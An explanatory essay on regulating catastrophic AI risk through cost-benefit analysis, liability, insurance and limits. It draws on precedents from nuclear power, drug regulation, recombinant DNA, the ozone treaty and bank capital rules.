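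Phillips-Robins, who prefers rough numbers to none, reported in 2022 that no public US regulatory analysis had tried to calculate the value of regulating misaligned AI or of reducing the harm from pandemics. The Supreme Court, he added, had sometimes allowed agencies to treat small, uncertain risks as zero. He proposes telling agencies not to ignore a risk merely because its probability falls below an arbitrary threshold. He would also have each relevant agency send the White House an annual report with expert estimates of the catastrophic risks in its field, along with the uncertainties and possible remedies.

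Phillips-Robins also wants to guard against policies that rest on tiny probabilities. Some scientists once suggested that a particle accelerator had a minute chance of creating an object that would destroy the Earth. If extinction is bad enough, multiplying the loss by even that probability might justify banning accelerators, and anyone could block a project by inventing a way for it to end the world. He would therefore require a convincing explanation in words whenever a calculation depends on a very small chance of an enormous loss. He adds that agencies should give less weight to a speculative estimate the further it departs from what similar policies have achieved.

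An agency proposing an AI rule should explain the rule's effect as well as the danger. It could publish how much the rule must reduce the probability of catastrophe to break even, describe how the rule would do so, and release any test results that support that account. Critics who reject every estimate of the probability of extinction could still examine whether the safeguard works.

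## Whether liability and insurance can price catastrophic risk

A government that distrusts every published probability of an AI catastrophe could leave the estimate to people who lose money when they get it wrong. If courts make developers pay for the harm their systems cause, developers have a reason to study the danger. If developers then buy insurance, the insurer has to price that danger, and it can charge careless firms more or refuse to cover them until they add safeguards.

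### When liability works

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation: whether firms or authorities know more about the danger, whether firms could pay in full for the harm they do, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. AI developers usually know more about their models than any agency, which favours liability. But liability works badly if the developer can't pay or is never sued, and both become likely in a catastrophe.

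Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" when it has too few assets to pay the damages it owes. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion runs a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $500 billion, but the firm expects to pay only $10 billion, because it can't pay more than the $1 trillion it owns.

Such a firm also has little reason to limit the size of the disaster. A measure that reduced the harm from $50 trillion to $5 trillion would save it nothing, because either sum would bankrupt it. The law professor Gabriel Weil makes this point in Noema about an AI system that kills a million people.

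Bankruptcy can also encourage care, because money spent on precautions is money that a court can no longer take. In the example, however, this lowers the cost of a dollar's worth of precautions only to 99 cents. Studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence that judgment-proof firms take too little care, according to Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

### Charging for near misses

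After human extinction, nobody would be left to bring or hear a lawsuit. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. He therefore proposes making developers pay earlier, when an AI system causes less severe harm, by adding punitive damages for the catastrophe that the same conduct might have caused.

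In the example, the firm would not pay for $490 billion of the expected harm. To make it pay for all of the expected harm, courts would have to divide that $490 billion among the near misses they expected the firm to have.

| Expected number of near misses | Punitive damages for each |
|---|---|
| 20 | $24.5 billion |
| 5 | $98 billion |
| 0.5 | $980 billion |
| 0.1 | $4.9 trillion |

If near misses are rare, the damages exceed what the firm is worth, and it is judgment-proof again. In the discussion below his summary *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that the plan would not work well if developers expected few warning shots. Developers might also learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way of preventing the small harm would also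 reduce the larger danger.

US law would have to change considerably. Victims must usually prove that a developer failed to take reasonable care, and courts do not treat declining to build the system as a reasonable precaution. Weil would make developers liable even when they were careful, as the law already does for some abnormally dangerous activities. Punitive damages also require malice or recklessness, and no precedent bases them on harm that never happened. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes.

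Even then, a court would need the probability of a catastrophe to calculate the damages, so the dispute over that probability would move from an agency to the court. If the court used the superforecasters' 0.38% instead of the AI experts' 3%, it would award about an eighth as much.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil disagrees with three scholars who see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) argues that combining liability and regulation generally works better than using either alone, because regulators know too little to set perfect rules and liability is too weak when firms can escape lawsuits or cannot pay.

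### When insurers reduce harm

Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer could then train or release a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it. The insurance has to be compulsory because a judgment-proof firm gains little by insuring against damages it would never pay.

Insurance can make firms less careful because somebody else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers fight it with inspections, deductibles, safety conditions and premiums that vary with risk. Trout asks when these efforts do more good than the moral hazard does harm. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in the AI insurance business, which did not fund the research.)

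Trout finds that insurers can do the most good where other pressures on firms are weak. Customers already punish companies whose products hurt them, so insurers can add more when a rare catastrophe would mainly hurt outsiders. Insurers also put more effort into safety when they cover a few large firms for large sums, and when one specialised insurer serves the whole industry, because a single insurer doesn't have to share the savings from its safety research with competitors.

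Frontier AI has several of the problems that Trout thinks insurers could correct. Developers are racing for market share, much of the benefit of their safety research goes to competitors, and one firm's accident could ruin the reputation of them all. Trout considers these problems more important than judgment-proofness, because the largest technology companies could easily pay a $20 billion claim, an amount equal to about the most commercial insurance that any company carries.

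But $20 billion is only 0.04% of the harm in the example. Insurance on that scale would raise the expected payment to victims from $10 billion to $10.2 billion, so the premium would do almost nothing to make the firm account for the full risk. Any real improvement would have to come from the insurer's inspections and the conditions it sets for coverage.

Trout recommends requiring a few leading developers to buy at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. The insurer could not exclude biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure, which insurers normally exclude. Developers could not use a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would do little to correct the parent's overconfidence. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few would offer cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, with premiums of 6% to 10% of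 the maximum payout, and that the market would fail to provide cover much above $500 million. The government would then have to push developers into forming a mutual insurer that they owned together, or force insurance companies to share the risk.

Mandatory insurance might be a good way to pay for expert inspectors, but it is hardly an alternative to regulation, because the government would still decide which catastrophes to cover, how much insurance to require and who had to buy it.

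### What makes a risk uninsurable

Pooling risks works badly when the losses are correlated. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $200,000. If the losses are independent, premiums of a little over $20 million a year will usually cover them. If all the businesses rely on the same AI model and fail together, the average yearly loss is the same, but about once a century the insurer owes $2 billion.

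AI catastrophes would also be hard to price because there are no past losses to study and because losses from some of the dangers may be fat-tailed. Insurers could raise more capital by selling catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a high return but use their money to cover losses if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes the existing use of these bonds for natural disasters and cyberattacks. The bonds spread a loss among more people, but investors still have to decide what return would justify the risk.

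Insurers have become wary even of ordinary AI lawsuits. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, published by Tech Policy Press, cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. Another insurer, Mosaic, said the technology was too much of a "black box". According to EconoFact, OpenAI could not buy as much cover as it might need for litigation, and Anthropic was reportedly using some of its own money towards a $1.5 billion settlement.

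LawAI lists four start-ups, including Armilla AI and Testudo, that are competing to help insurers price AI risk and provide dedicated cover. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), Gregory Allen proposes four government interventions to help strengthen the AI insurance market.

Insurance may not cover an AI catastrophe. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure, and limit what they pay for any one claim. Anthropic warned investors before selling shares to the public that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

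### Four precedents

Nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent. American utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required utilities to carry insurance, settled who would be liable and committed the government to help with losses above the insured amount. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, which inspects reactors and charges more for those it considers riskier. Trout reports that the pool's ratings agree fairly well with those of the nuclear regulator.

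The pool's premiums may even have reflected the risk more accurately than the official estimates did. A 1981 study calculated that insurers were charging as if a reactor would suffer serious core damage once in 400 years of operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. However, insurers also charge more when they are uncertain, so the premiums may have overstated how likely they thought an accident was.

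The pool's policies cap payouts, so its premiums depend much more on how often accidents happen than on how bad the worst one could be. An insurer that owes at most $500 million pays the same for a $1 billion accident as for a $1 trillion one. Its premium can be a useful estimate of accident frequency, but it doesn't cover most of the losses from a catastrophe.

Insurers did much worse with terrorism. Before September 11, 2001, they usually covered it in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or raised prices sharply. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the premium per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. In 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and the government to pay most of the losses above a threshold.

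Trout judges that insurers have priced the risk of cyberattacks fairly well. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost them about $3 billion, but claims and related costs that year were only 32% of premiums. However, policies exclude or tightly limit coverage for many catastrophic scenarios, so past profits do not show that insurers could cover the worst attacks. Critics add that insurers struggle to tell which companies are safest, and Trout accepts that this would be very difficult for AI too.

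During the COVID-19 pandemic, life insurers coped because they had long planned for epidemics. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns. Some believed their policies excluded pandemics, but courts ruled against them.

Trout concludes that insurers price dangers competently once they recognise them, even with little data, but fail when they have not thought of the danger. The four cases fit that conclusion, but in the successful ones the insurers had also limited how much they could lose, or knew from past epidemics roughly what to expect. None of the cases shows that insurers can price a catastrophe whose losses have no clear upper limit.

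### Pricing disasters that have not happened

If insurers fail mainly when they overlook a danger, it might help to have them consider more dangers. Carpenter and colleagues develop this idea in *Dark Speculation*, which divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. One team writes detailed scenarios, which moves events out of the unimagined category. Insurance underwriters then estimate each scenario's likelihood and cost, and the two groups repeat the process.

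In the simplest version of their model, catastrophes arrive at random at an average rate r, and each causes a loss of random size Z. The expected loss per year is

r × E[Z]

where E[Z] is the average loss. An analyst who counts only past events will put r at zero for a disaster that has never occurred. If underwriters give a new scenario a 1 in 500 yearly chance and a cost of $100 billion, it adds $200 million a year to the estimate. Carpenter and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, this process gives better estimates than relying on history alone. They also want to keep the writers independent of the underwriters and have them explain what causes each disaster and what could reduce the damage.

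Adding detail to a scenario makes its cost easier to estimate but its probability harder to estimate. The chance that terrorists will attack one named street corner at 11 a.m. on a given Tuesday is practically zero. Regulators need to know the chance of any attack of that kind, so underwriters have to decide how many similar events each scenario represents.

Every year the US Treasury publishes a terrorism scenario and requires all but the smallest insurers to estimate what they would have to pay. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose doing the same for AI. In the 2026 terrorism scenario, attackers crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury gives insurers the exact location and tells them how long to assume the cloud service will be down. An earlier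 scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion. The terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

As Carpenter and his co-authors describe it, the exercise estimates what a given disaster would cost, but not how likely it is. These estimates can be informative. Insurers know a lot about the cost of a week without cloud computing, whether terrorists or an AI system caused the outage. They know much less about a disaster that spreads from one system to another across the world, and the proposal acknowledges that such cascades are a serious difficulty.

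The estimates would still leave a wide range of prices. If a scenario would cost $240 billion and its yearly chance is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the expected loss is between $24 million and $2.4 billion a year. An underwriter who picked a figure in the middle would be guessing. But the cost estimate alone is useful for breakeven analysis. A rule that costs $100 million a year would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of that disaster by at least 1 in 2,400.

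Regulators could check how much the insurers know by publishing the spread of estimates as well as the total, and by asking how the figure would change if a particular safeguard were in place. Agreement among insurers would be weak evidence if most of them used the same commercial software. An insurer that only fills in a form also loses no money when its estimate is wrong, so the exercise lacks the main advantage that markets were supposed to offer. A premium for actual cover would be stronger evidence, but only for losses up to the policy's limit.

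### Prices or limits

Even with a perfect estimate of the danger, a government would still have to decide whether to charge for the risky activity or limit it. In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Weitzman (1974) asked when a government should set a price for an activity, such as a pollution tax, and when it should limit the quantity. A government that knew everything could get the same result either way. If it does not know firms' costs, a price leaves the quantity uncertain, while a limit fixes the quantity but may be needlessly expensive. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price per flight would be an efficient way to choose the planes, but too few might come, so it is better to order the flights.

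Roughly, a price works better than a quantity limit when the harm from each extra unit rises more slowly than the cost of avoiding it, as Hill (2024) explains in *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty*. One more tonne of carbon dioxide does about as much harm as the last, so most economists prefer carbon taxes. Newell and Pizer found in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* that a price on greenhouse gases would bring several times the expected net benefits of a quantity limit.

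Whether a limit or a tax is better for a technology that becomes catastrophic past some point depends on how much regulators know about where that point is. Suppose that the gain from expanding an AI system by one more unit at scale q is either 12 − q or 8 − q, with equal probability, and only the developer knows which. If the scale passes a hidden trigger point, society loses 1,000. The table compares the best tax with the best limit.

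| Trigger point is equally likely to be anywhere | Best tax per unit | Average net gain with tax | Best limit | Average net gain with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 250 units | 4 | 20 | 6 units | 18 |
| From 6 to 8 units | 6 | 34 | 6 units | 42 |

In the top row, the tax does better because every extra unit adds 4 to expected harm, and nobody knows where the cliff is precisely enough to set a limit below it. In the bottom row, the limit does better. Each unit between 6 and 8 adds 500 to expected harm, and a tax high enough to stop an eager developer at 6 would also stop a less eager one at 2.

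Both rows assume that the regulator has probabilities for the trigger point and knows how much developers might gain. Hill drops the assumption of known probabilities and judges each policy by its worst expected result, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. If regulators know only the range of possible cost curves, the best limit is always at least as good as the best tax, and strictly better when they know little about how steeply costs rise. Hill models climate change and assumes that damage rises smoothly, so the result does not transfer directly to a sudden AI catastrophe. But AI regulators face the same problem, because nobody knows what charge would persuade a developer to stop expanding.

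Premiums and damages act as prices, so a developer that expects large enough gains will pay them and continue. A limit can stop the developer, but regulators still have to decide where to set it. If they plan for the worst case and can't rule out a trigger at any scale, they will permit nothing, which is the problem with maximin.

Governments can combine the two methods. Weitzman saw no good theoretical reason to consider only a single price or a single quantity. A government could, for example, forbid the release of models that give too much help with biological weapons in tests, and leave courts and insurers to deal with harm from the models it allows.

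## How past precaution and past restraint turned out

Regulators have often had to decide whether to act on a suspected danger before anyone knew whether it was real. Later evidence settled many of those cases, and several researchers have tried to use them to find out whether regulators more often restrict safe things or permit dangerous ones. Their answers depend heavily on how they chose their cases.

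### Counting mistakes

The European Environment Agency published the best-known collection of cases, *Late lessons from early warnings*, in two volumes (2001 and 2013). Every case study in the first volume is a false negative, in which someone raised an alarm and governments took no preventive action. For example, a British factory inspector described the harm done by asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the second volume, reports that the first volume's editors had asked industry representatives for cases of needless precaution, but no suitable example emerged.

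A collection like this can show that governments ignore good warnings, but not how often warnings are good. Suppose scientists raise 1,000 alarms and 30 prove correct. A historian who studies only the 30 disasters will find an early warning before every one, but can't learn from them that a regulator hearing any of the 1,000 alarms should have given it only a 3% chance of being right. Acting on every alarm would still be worthwhile if the harm from the average disaster were more than 33 times the cost of the average precaution.

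Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature and interviewed experts to compile a list of 88 alleged false positives. Most came from a few works, several of them by critics of regulation. A case counted as a false positive only if a regulator had acted on the suspected risk and later science gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

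Only four of the 88 passed. About a third were real risks, such as acid rain, which damaged high-altitude forests in the eastern United States. Scientists had not reached a firm conclusion on another third, including the long-term effects of mobile phones. Most of the others were alarms that no regulator had acted on, such as the supposed link between the measles vaccine and autism, or cases where critics had considered only part of the danger. A few were trade-offs between two risks. Nitrites in bacon can form carcinogens but also prevent botulism, so in 1978 US officials lowered the permitted amount instead of banning them.

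The four that passed are an odd group:

| Case | What US officials did | What they had feared |
|---|---|---|
| Southern corn leaf blight, 1971 | Had farmers plant more corn | Another ruined harvest |
| Swine flu, 1976 | Began vaccinating the whole population | A pandemic like that of 1918 |
| Saccharin, 1977 | Required a warning label | Cancer, which it caused in rats |
| Food irradiation, from the late 1960s | Stopped approving new uses for over a decade | Harm to people who ate the food |

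Only saccharin and irradiation involved restricting a product, so the study is weak evidence of how often regulators wrongly hold back a technology. Four out of 88 is also not an error rate for precaution, because the 88 are cases that somebody complained about, and the definition treats every undecided case as if the regulator had been right to act. Among the cases that Hansen and colleagues classed as either real risks or false positives, about 12% were false positives.

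Even that figure depends on how Hansen and Tickner decided which risks were real. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that they called many highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. They sometimes treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as measurements, and sometimes treated a disputed statistical association as proof of cause. Cox thinks such criteria could explain why they found so few false positives. This serious criticism undermines their claim that false positives are rare compared with false negatives. Neither their list nor the agency's collection is a random sample of regulators' decisions.

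A further difficulty, as swine flu shows, is that a false positive may have been a sensible decision. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a virus resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate everyone, but the pandemic never came. Officials suspended the programme after reports of 107 cases of a rare neurological disease, six of them fatal. By then about 40 million people had received the vaccine.

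By Hansen and Tickner's figures, the programme and the lawsuits that followed cost roughly $220 million. The 1957 flu pandemic had killed 70,000 people in the United States and cost the country $7 billion. If vaccination would have prevented half the financial loss from a similar pandemic, the programme was worth its cost as long as the probability of such a pandemic was above about 6%, leaving aside the harm the vaccine did. Hansen and Tickner say that even with hindsight the decision was not obviously wrong. However, one adviser had proposed another option, which was to make the vaccine and store it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The head of the disease-control agency thought distribution would then take too long, and the committee never properly discussed the proposal.

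### Japan's nuclear shutdown

To find out what a precaution caused, researchers need to compare people it affected to different degrees. Such a comparison became possible in Japan after the tsunami of March 2011 wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and the country shut down its other reactors over the following year. Those reactors had supplied more than a quarter of Japan's electricity, and utilities replaced them largely with imported fossil fuels. Electricity prices rose most in the regions that had relied most on nuclear power.

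In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared regions of Japan where electricity prices rose by different amounts after the Fukushima accident. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. Neidell and his colleagues estimated that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which contain 28% of Japan's population. They concluded that halting nuclear power had contributed to more deaths than the accident itself.

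*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) studied the government's campaigns to save electricity. The savings targets differed between regions and over time, and extreme temperatures killed more people where the targets were higher, mainly because people used less air conditioning, as the government had encouraged. The paper estimates 7,710 premature deaths a year from 2011 to 2015. EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, describes all these deaths as heat-related, but eceee's *Energy saving policies could put lives at risk as global heating intensifies* reports that only about 60% occurred in summer.

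If the effect Neidell and his co-authors found was equally strong across the country, it amounts to about 1,100 deaths a year, a seventh of He and Tanaka's figure. The two studies measure different effects, so both could be right, but the gap is a reason not to rely too heavily on either number. Both estimates also depend on the assumption that nothing else raised deaths in the regions with higher prices or stricter targets.

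Even the lower death toll is hard to justify by the accidents the shutdown may have prevented. To offset the deaths He and Tanaka estimated, the shutdown would have had to prevent an accident that killed 10,000 people about every 16 months. Neither death toll includes the effects of air pollution from the extra fossil fuels.

These estimates do not show that every shutdown would have been as deadly. The earthquake and tsunami had also damaged conventional power stations, so Japan would have been short of electricity for a time anyway. Many of the deaths that He and Tanaka found came from how people saved power, and a government could close its reactors while still telling elderly people to keep the air conditioning on.

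### Thalidomide and the missing medicines

Keeping thalidomide off the US market is the most famous success of precaution in medicine. A West German company began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. More than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations. An American company applied to sell it in 1960, but Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for more evidence. She still had not approved it when doctors in other countries connected it with the birth defects, so the United States had very few cases. In 1962 Congress passed a law requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

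Charles Hooper and David Henderson, two critics of the FDA, question both parts of this story in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation* (2024). They see no reason to think the agency would never have approved thalidomide, and they quote two drug researchers who believe that even the 1962 law would not have kept it off the market. They add, in a passage reproduced in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, that the FDA could already reject unsafe drugs under rules dating from 1938. The 1962 law mainly added a requirement to prove that a drug was effective, and thalidomide was.

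If they are right, the delay itself protected Americans by giving evidence time to arrive from countries that had gone first. Waiting has a high option value for a country in that position. But if every country had waited, nobody would have learned about the malformations this way.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) tried to measure what the 1962 law cost. Companies introduced 16 drugs with new active ingredients each year after the law, compared with the roughly 41 that earlier trends predicted. Peltzman weighed the lost benefits of good drugs against the money patients no longer wasted on useless ones, and found a net loss equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on all drug purchases.

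The law was supposed to keep useless drugs off the market, but it seems to have blocked good drugs at least as much as bad ones. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) describes how Peltzman tested this. After the law, drugs that the American Medical Association judged ineffective made up a slightly larger share of sales than before, and new drugs did no better at keeping their sales once doctors and patients had experience of them.

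The estimate still depends on assuming that the 1950s trend would have continued. Peltzman's comparison with Britain, where the number of new drugs fell much less, makes that more plausible, though Britain is an imperfect check because it also set up a drug-safety committee after thalidomide. Peltzman also judged the losses from unsafe drugs before 1962 to have been trivial, but a short period without a disaster is weak evidence of how often to expect one. The FDA was also already reviewing drugs for safety in that period, so his result is evidence against the 1962 requirement to prove effectiveness, not against the safety review under the 1938 rules that held up thalidomide.

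Later studies mostly concern the speed of review. Mulligan cites work by Tomas Philipson and colleagues on a 1992 reform under which companies paid fees for faster reviews, which found large gains for patients and companies with very little loss of safety. However, Daniel Carpenter and two co-authors reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before the reform's deadlines were more likely to run into safety problems later. Faster reviews can therefore do little harm on average even though decisions rushed to meet a deadline are riskier.

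The harm from delay is easier to isolate with generic drugs, because doctors already know that they work. In 2015 the typical application for a new generic took 42 months to approve. In 2017 the FDA started giving priority to drugs with few competitors, and approvals rose from 54 a month to 73. Inflation-adjusted drug prices fell by 1.5% over two years, having risen by 3.7% over the previous two. Mulligan calculates that the benefit to consumers outweighs the weaker incentive to invent new drugs. But the link between approvals and prices is loose, since prices fell even faster over the next two years, when approvals had slowed to 61 a month.

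The right amount of caution also varies with the disease. Drug trials usually allow a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass by luck. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the threshold for each of 25 deadly diseases that would do patients the least harm overall. It was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and which they assumed had no existing treatment. It was 1.2% for prostate cancer, so the usual standard is slightly too lax for that disease.

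Officials may not choose the best threshold even when they know it. The economist Alex Tabarrok says in Marginal Revolution's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023) that people who die waiting for a drug are buried in an "invisible graveyard". The victims of a bad drug can be identified and can sue, but nobody can identify the patients a delayed drug would have saved, so regulators have a reason to delay too much. Mulligan points out another hidden harm of delay from the COVID-19 pandemic, when people waiting for a vaccine turned to other remedies, some of them dangerous, that nobody had to prove safe or effective.

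The bias in this case is the opposite of the one in *Late lessons*, which collects disasters and so leaves out people harmed by precaution. Hansen and colleagues' list of alleged false positives would also miss most of these people, because harms such as the lack of a drug that was never invented go unreported.

### Recombinant DNA and the ozone layer

The rules on recombinant DNA are a counterexample to Finkelstein's worry that early restrictions become permanent. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the halt with graded precautions. The more worrying experiments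 would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them.

In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health adopted similar rules for the research it funded. Further experiments suggested that the danger was much smaller than feared, and the agency began relaxing the rules within three years. By 1982 the FDA had approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

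It probably helped that the agency could revise its guidelines without going back to Congress. It probably also helped that the scientists who had asked for the rules wanted to do the experiments, which gave them a strong reason to find out whether the rules were necessary. Food irradiation had less support among consumers, who were reluctant to buy irradiated food even after the FDA allowed more of it.

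The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can act on a global danger before scientists have proved it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Researchers were still arguing about its cause in September 1987, when countries agreed under the Protocol to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Measurements from research aircraft soon confirmed that chlorine from CFCs was responsible. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to phase out the gases.

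The Montreal Protocol is a precedent for acting before full proof, but not for acting on speculation. Governments had a detailed chemical theory, 13 years of research and an observed hole in the ozone layer, which would probably have been enough evidence for Finkelstein.

The ozone layer was also an unusually easy case. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could develop substitutes at a tolerable price. Scientists could measure both the gases and the ozone, and the treaty required members to review the controls regularly, so they could tighten them as evidence arrived. Even so, some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, a side effect that took decades to deal with. The members agreed to cut those gases too in 2016.

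### Simple and complex rules for banks

Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators tried to measure the risks in banking very precisely. A bank's capital is the money that absorbs its losses before its depositors and lenders suffer. The simplest measure of safety, the leverage ratio, is capital divided by total assets. A bank with $4 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets has a leverage ratio of 4%. The risk-weighted ratio counts safer assets at less than their full value. If the same bank's assets have an average weight of 25%, its risk-weighted ratio is 16%, which makes the bank look much stronger.

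Basel I, the international banking rules agreed in 1988, took up 30 pages and used five risk weights. Basel II, agreed in 2004, was 347 pages long and let banks use their own models to calculate the weights. Haldane and Madouros (2012), in *The dog and the frisbee*, estimate that a large bank could need several million numbers for these calculations, many of them based on 30 years of data or less. The speech's title refers to the way dogs catch frisbees without doing any physics, by running so that their angle of gaze stays roughly constant.

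Haldane and Madouros of the Bank of England checked which ratio would have better predicted which banks failed or needed rescuing.

| Banks | Failures | Leverage ratio | Risk-weighted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 worldwide with assets over $100 billion | 37 | Predicted failure | Did not |
| About 8,500 in the United States, mostly small | 442 | Did not | Predicted failure |

Among the large banks, those that failed had begun with leverage ratios about 1.2 percentage points lower on average. Among the small banks, the risk-weighted capital ratio predicted failure better than the leverage ratio did, though people often cite the large-bank result as proof that simple rules are better. Haldane and Madouros suggest that the small banks' risks may have been easier to model. Another possibility is that US banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have encouraged them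 to buy riskier assets that only the risk-weighted ratio would reflect.

Later research broadly supports the split. In *Predicting bank failures*, Yang studied 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the leverage ratio was the better predictor for large banks, while both ratios mattered for smaller ones. Aikman et al. found that simple indicators often did better among large banks in many countries. Their simulations suggest that simple methods are more likely to outperform complex ones when data are scarce and the dangers are fat-tailed.

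When data are scarce, a complicated model fits accidents of the past as well as real patterns, so it predicts poorly. Haldane and Madouros showed this with a model that predicted bank failure from five standard indicators of a bank's health. When they fitted it to only 100 banks, it predicted other banks' failures worse than assuming that every bank was equally likely to fail. With 1,000 banks, it predicted better than that assumption but still worse than a single measure of how much cash and government debt a bank held.

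A good predictor may stop working once it becomes a rule. If regulators looked only at the leverage ratio, a bank could satisfy them while filling its books with the riskiest assets. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021), also at the Bank of England, explain that this is why the post-crisis rules, Basel III, use both ratios. Under the risk-weighted ratio, banks that take more risk must hold more capital. The leverage ratio limits banks' size relative to their capital, regardless of the risk they estimate with their models.

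### Disasters that did not happen

No laboratory started an epidemic with recombinant DNA in the years after Asilomar. We would expect that outcome whether the precautions worked or there had never been any danger.

A long period without a catastrophe is only weak evidence that a precaution worked, even if the precaution halved the risk. Suppose a technology has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a precaution reduces that chance to 1%. Over 30 years, the chance of no catastrophe is 74% with the precaution and 55% without it.

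Historians can better judge whether a precaution worked when they understand how the harm would have happened. In 2009 the NASA atmospheric scientist Paul Newman and his colleagues simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065. They assumed that production of ozone-depleting gases would have grown by 3% a year indefinitely, though governments would probably have stepped in at some point. But the chemistry is well established, so the simulation is good evidence that the treaty prevented very serious damage. The biologists who relaxed their rules after Asilomar also relied on experiments rather than on the absence of an epidemic.

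Historical evidence is weakest for human extinction, because none of these cases could have ended in it. Even if some could have, any record that survived would show no extinction. If 100 civilisations each took a 50% chance of destroying themselves, about 50 would survive, and all of them could truthfully write that they had never been destroyed. They would be wrong to treat that history as proof of safety, however long it was.

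### Which conditions frontier AI shares

The table compares four of these cases. They are famous ones, chosen with hindsight, so at most they suggest what to look for.

| Case | Substitutes | Could people measure the danger? | Could officials revise the rule? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Weakened bacteria and safer laboratories | Yes, by experiment | Easily | Research continued and the rules soon loosened |
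| Ozone treaty | Available at a tolerable price | Yes | Yes, at regular reviews | Large harm avoided |
| Japan's nuclear shutdown | Expensive imported fuel | Only roughly | Slowly | Probably thousands of deaths |
| 1962 drug law | Older drugs, where they existed | Yes, in trials | Only through Congress | Far fewer new drugs |

People gave up little through precaution where they could get most of what they wanted in another way. For frontier AI, how much they give up depends on what a rule restricts. Hardly anyone loses much if a model refuses to help design a pathogen. People lose more if a whole model is delayed. They can keep using the previous one, but it is no substitute if the new model could do something valuable that the old one could not.

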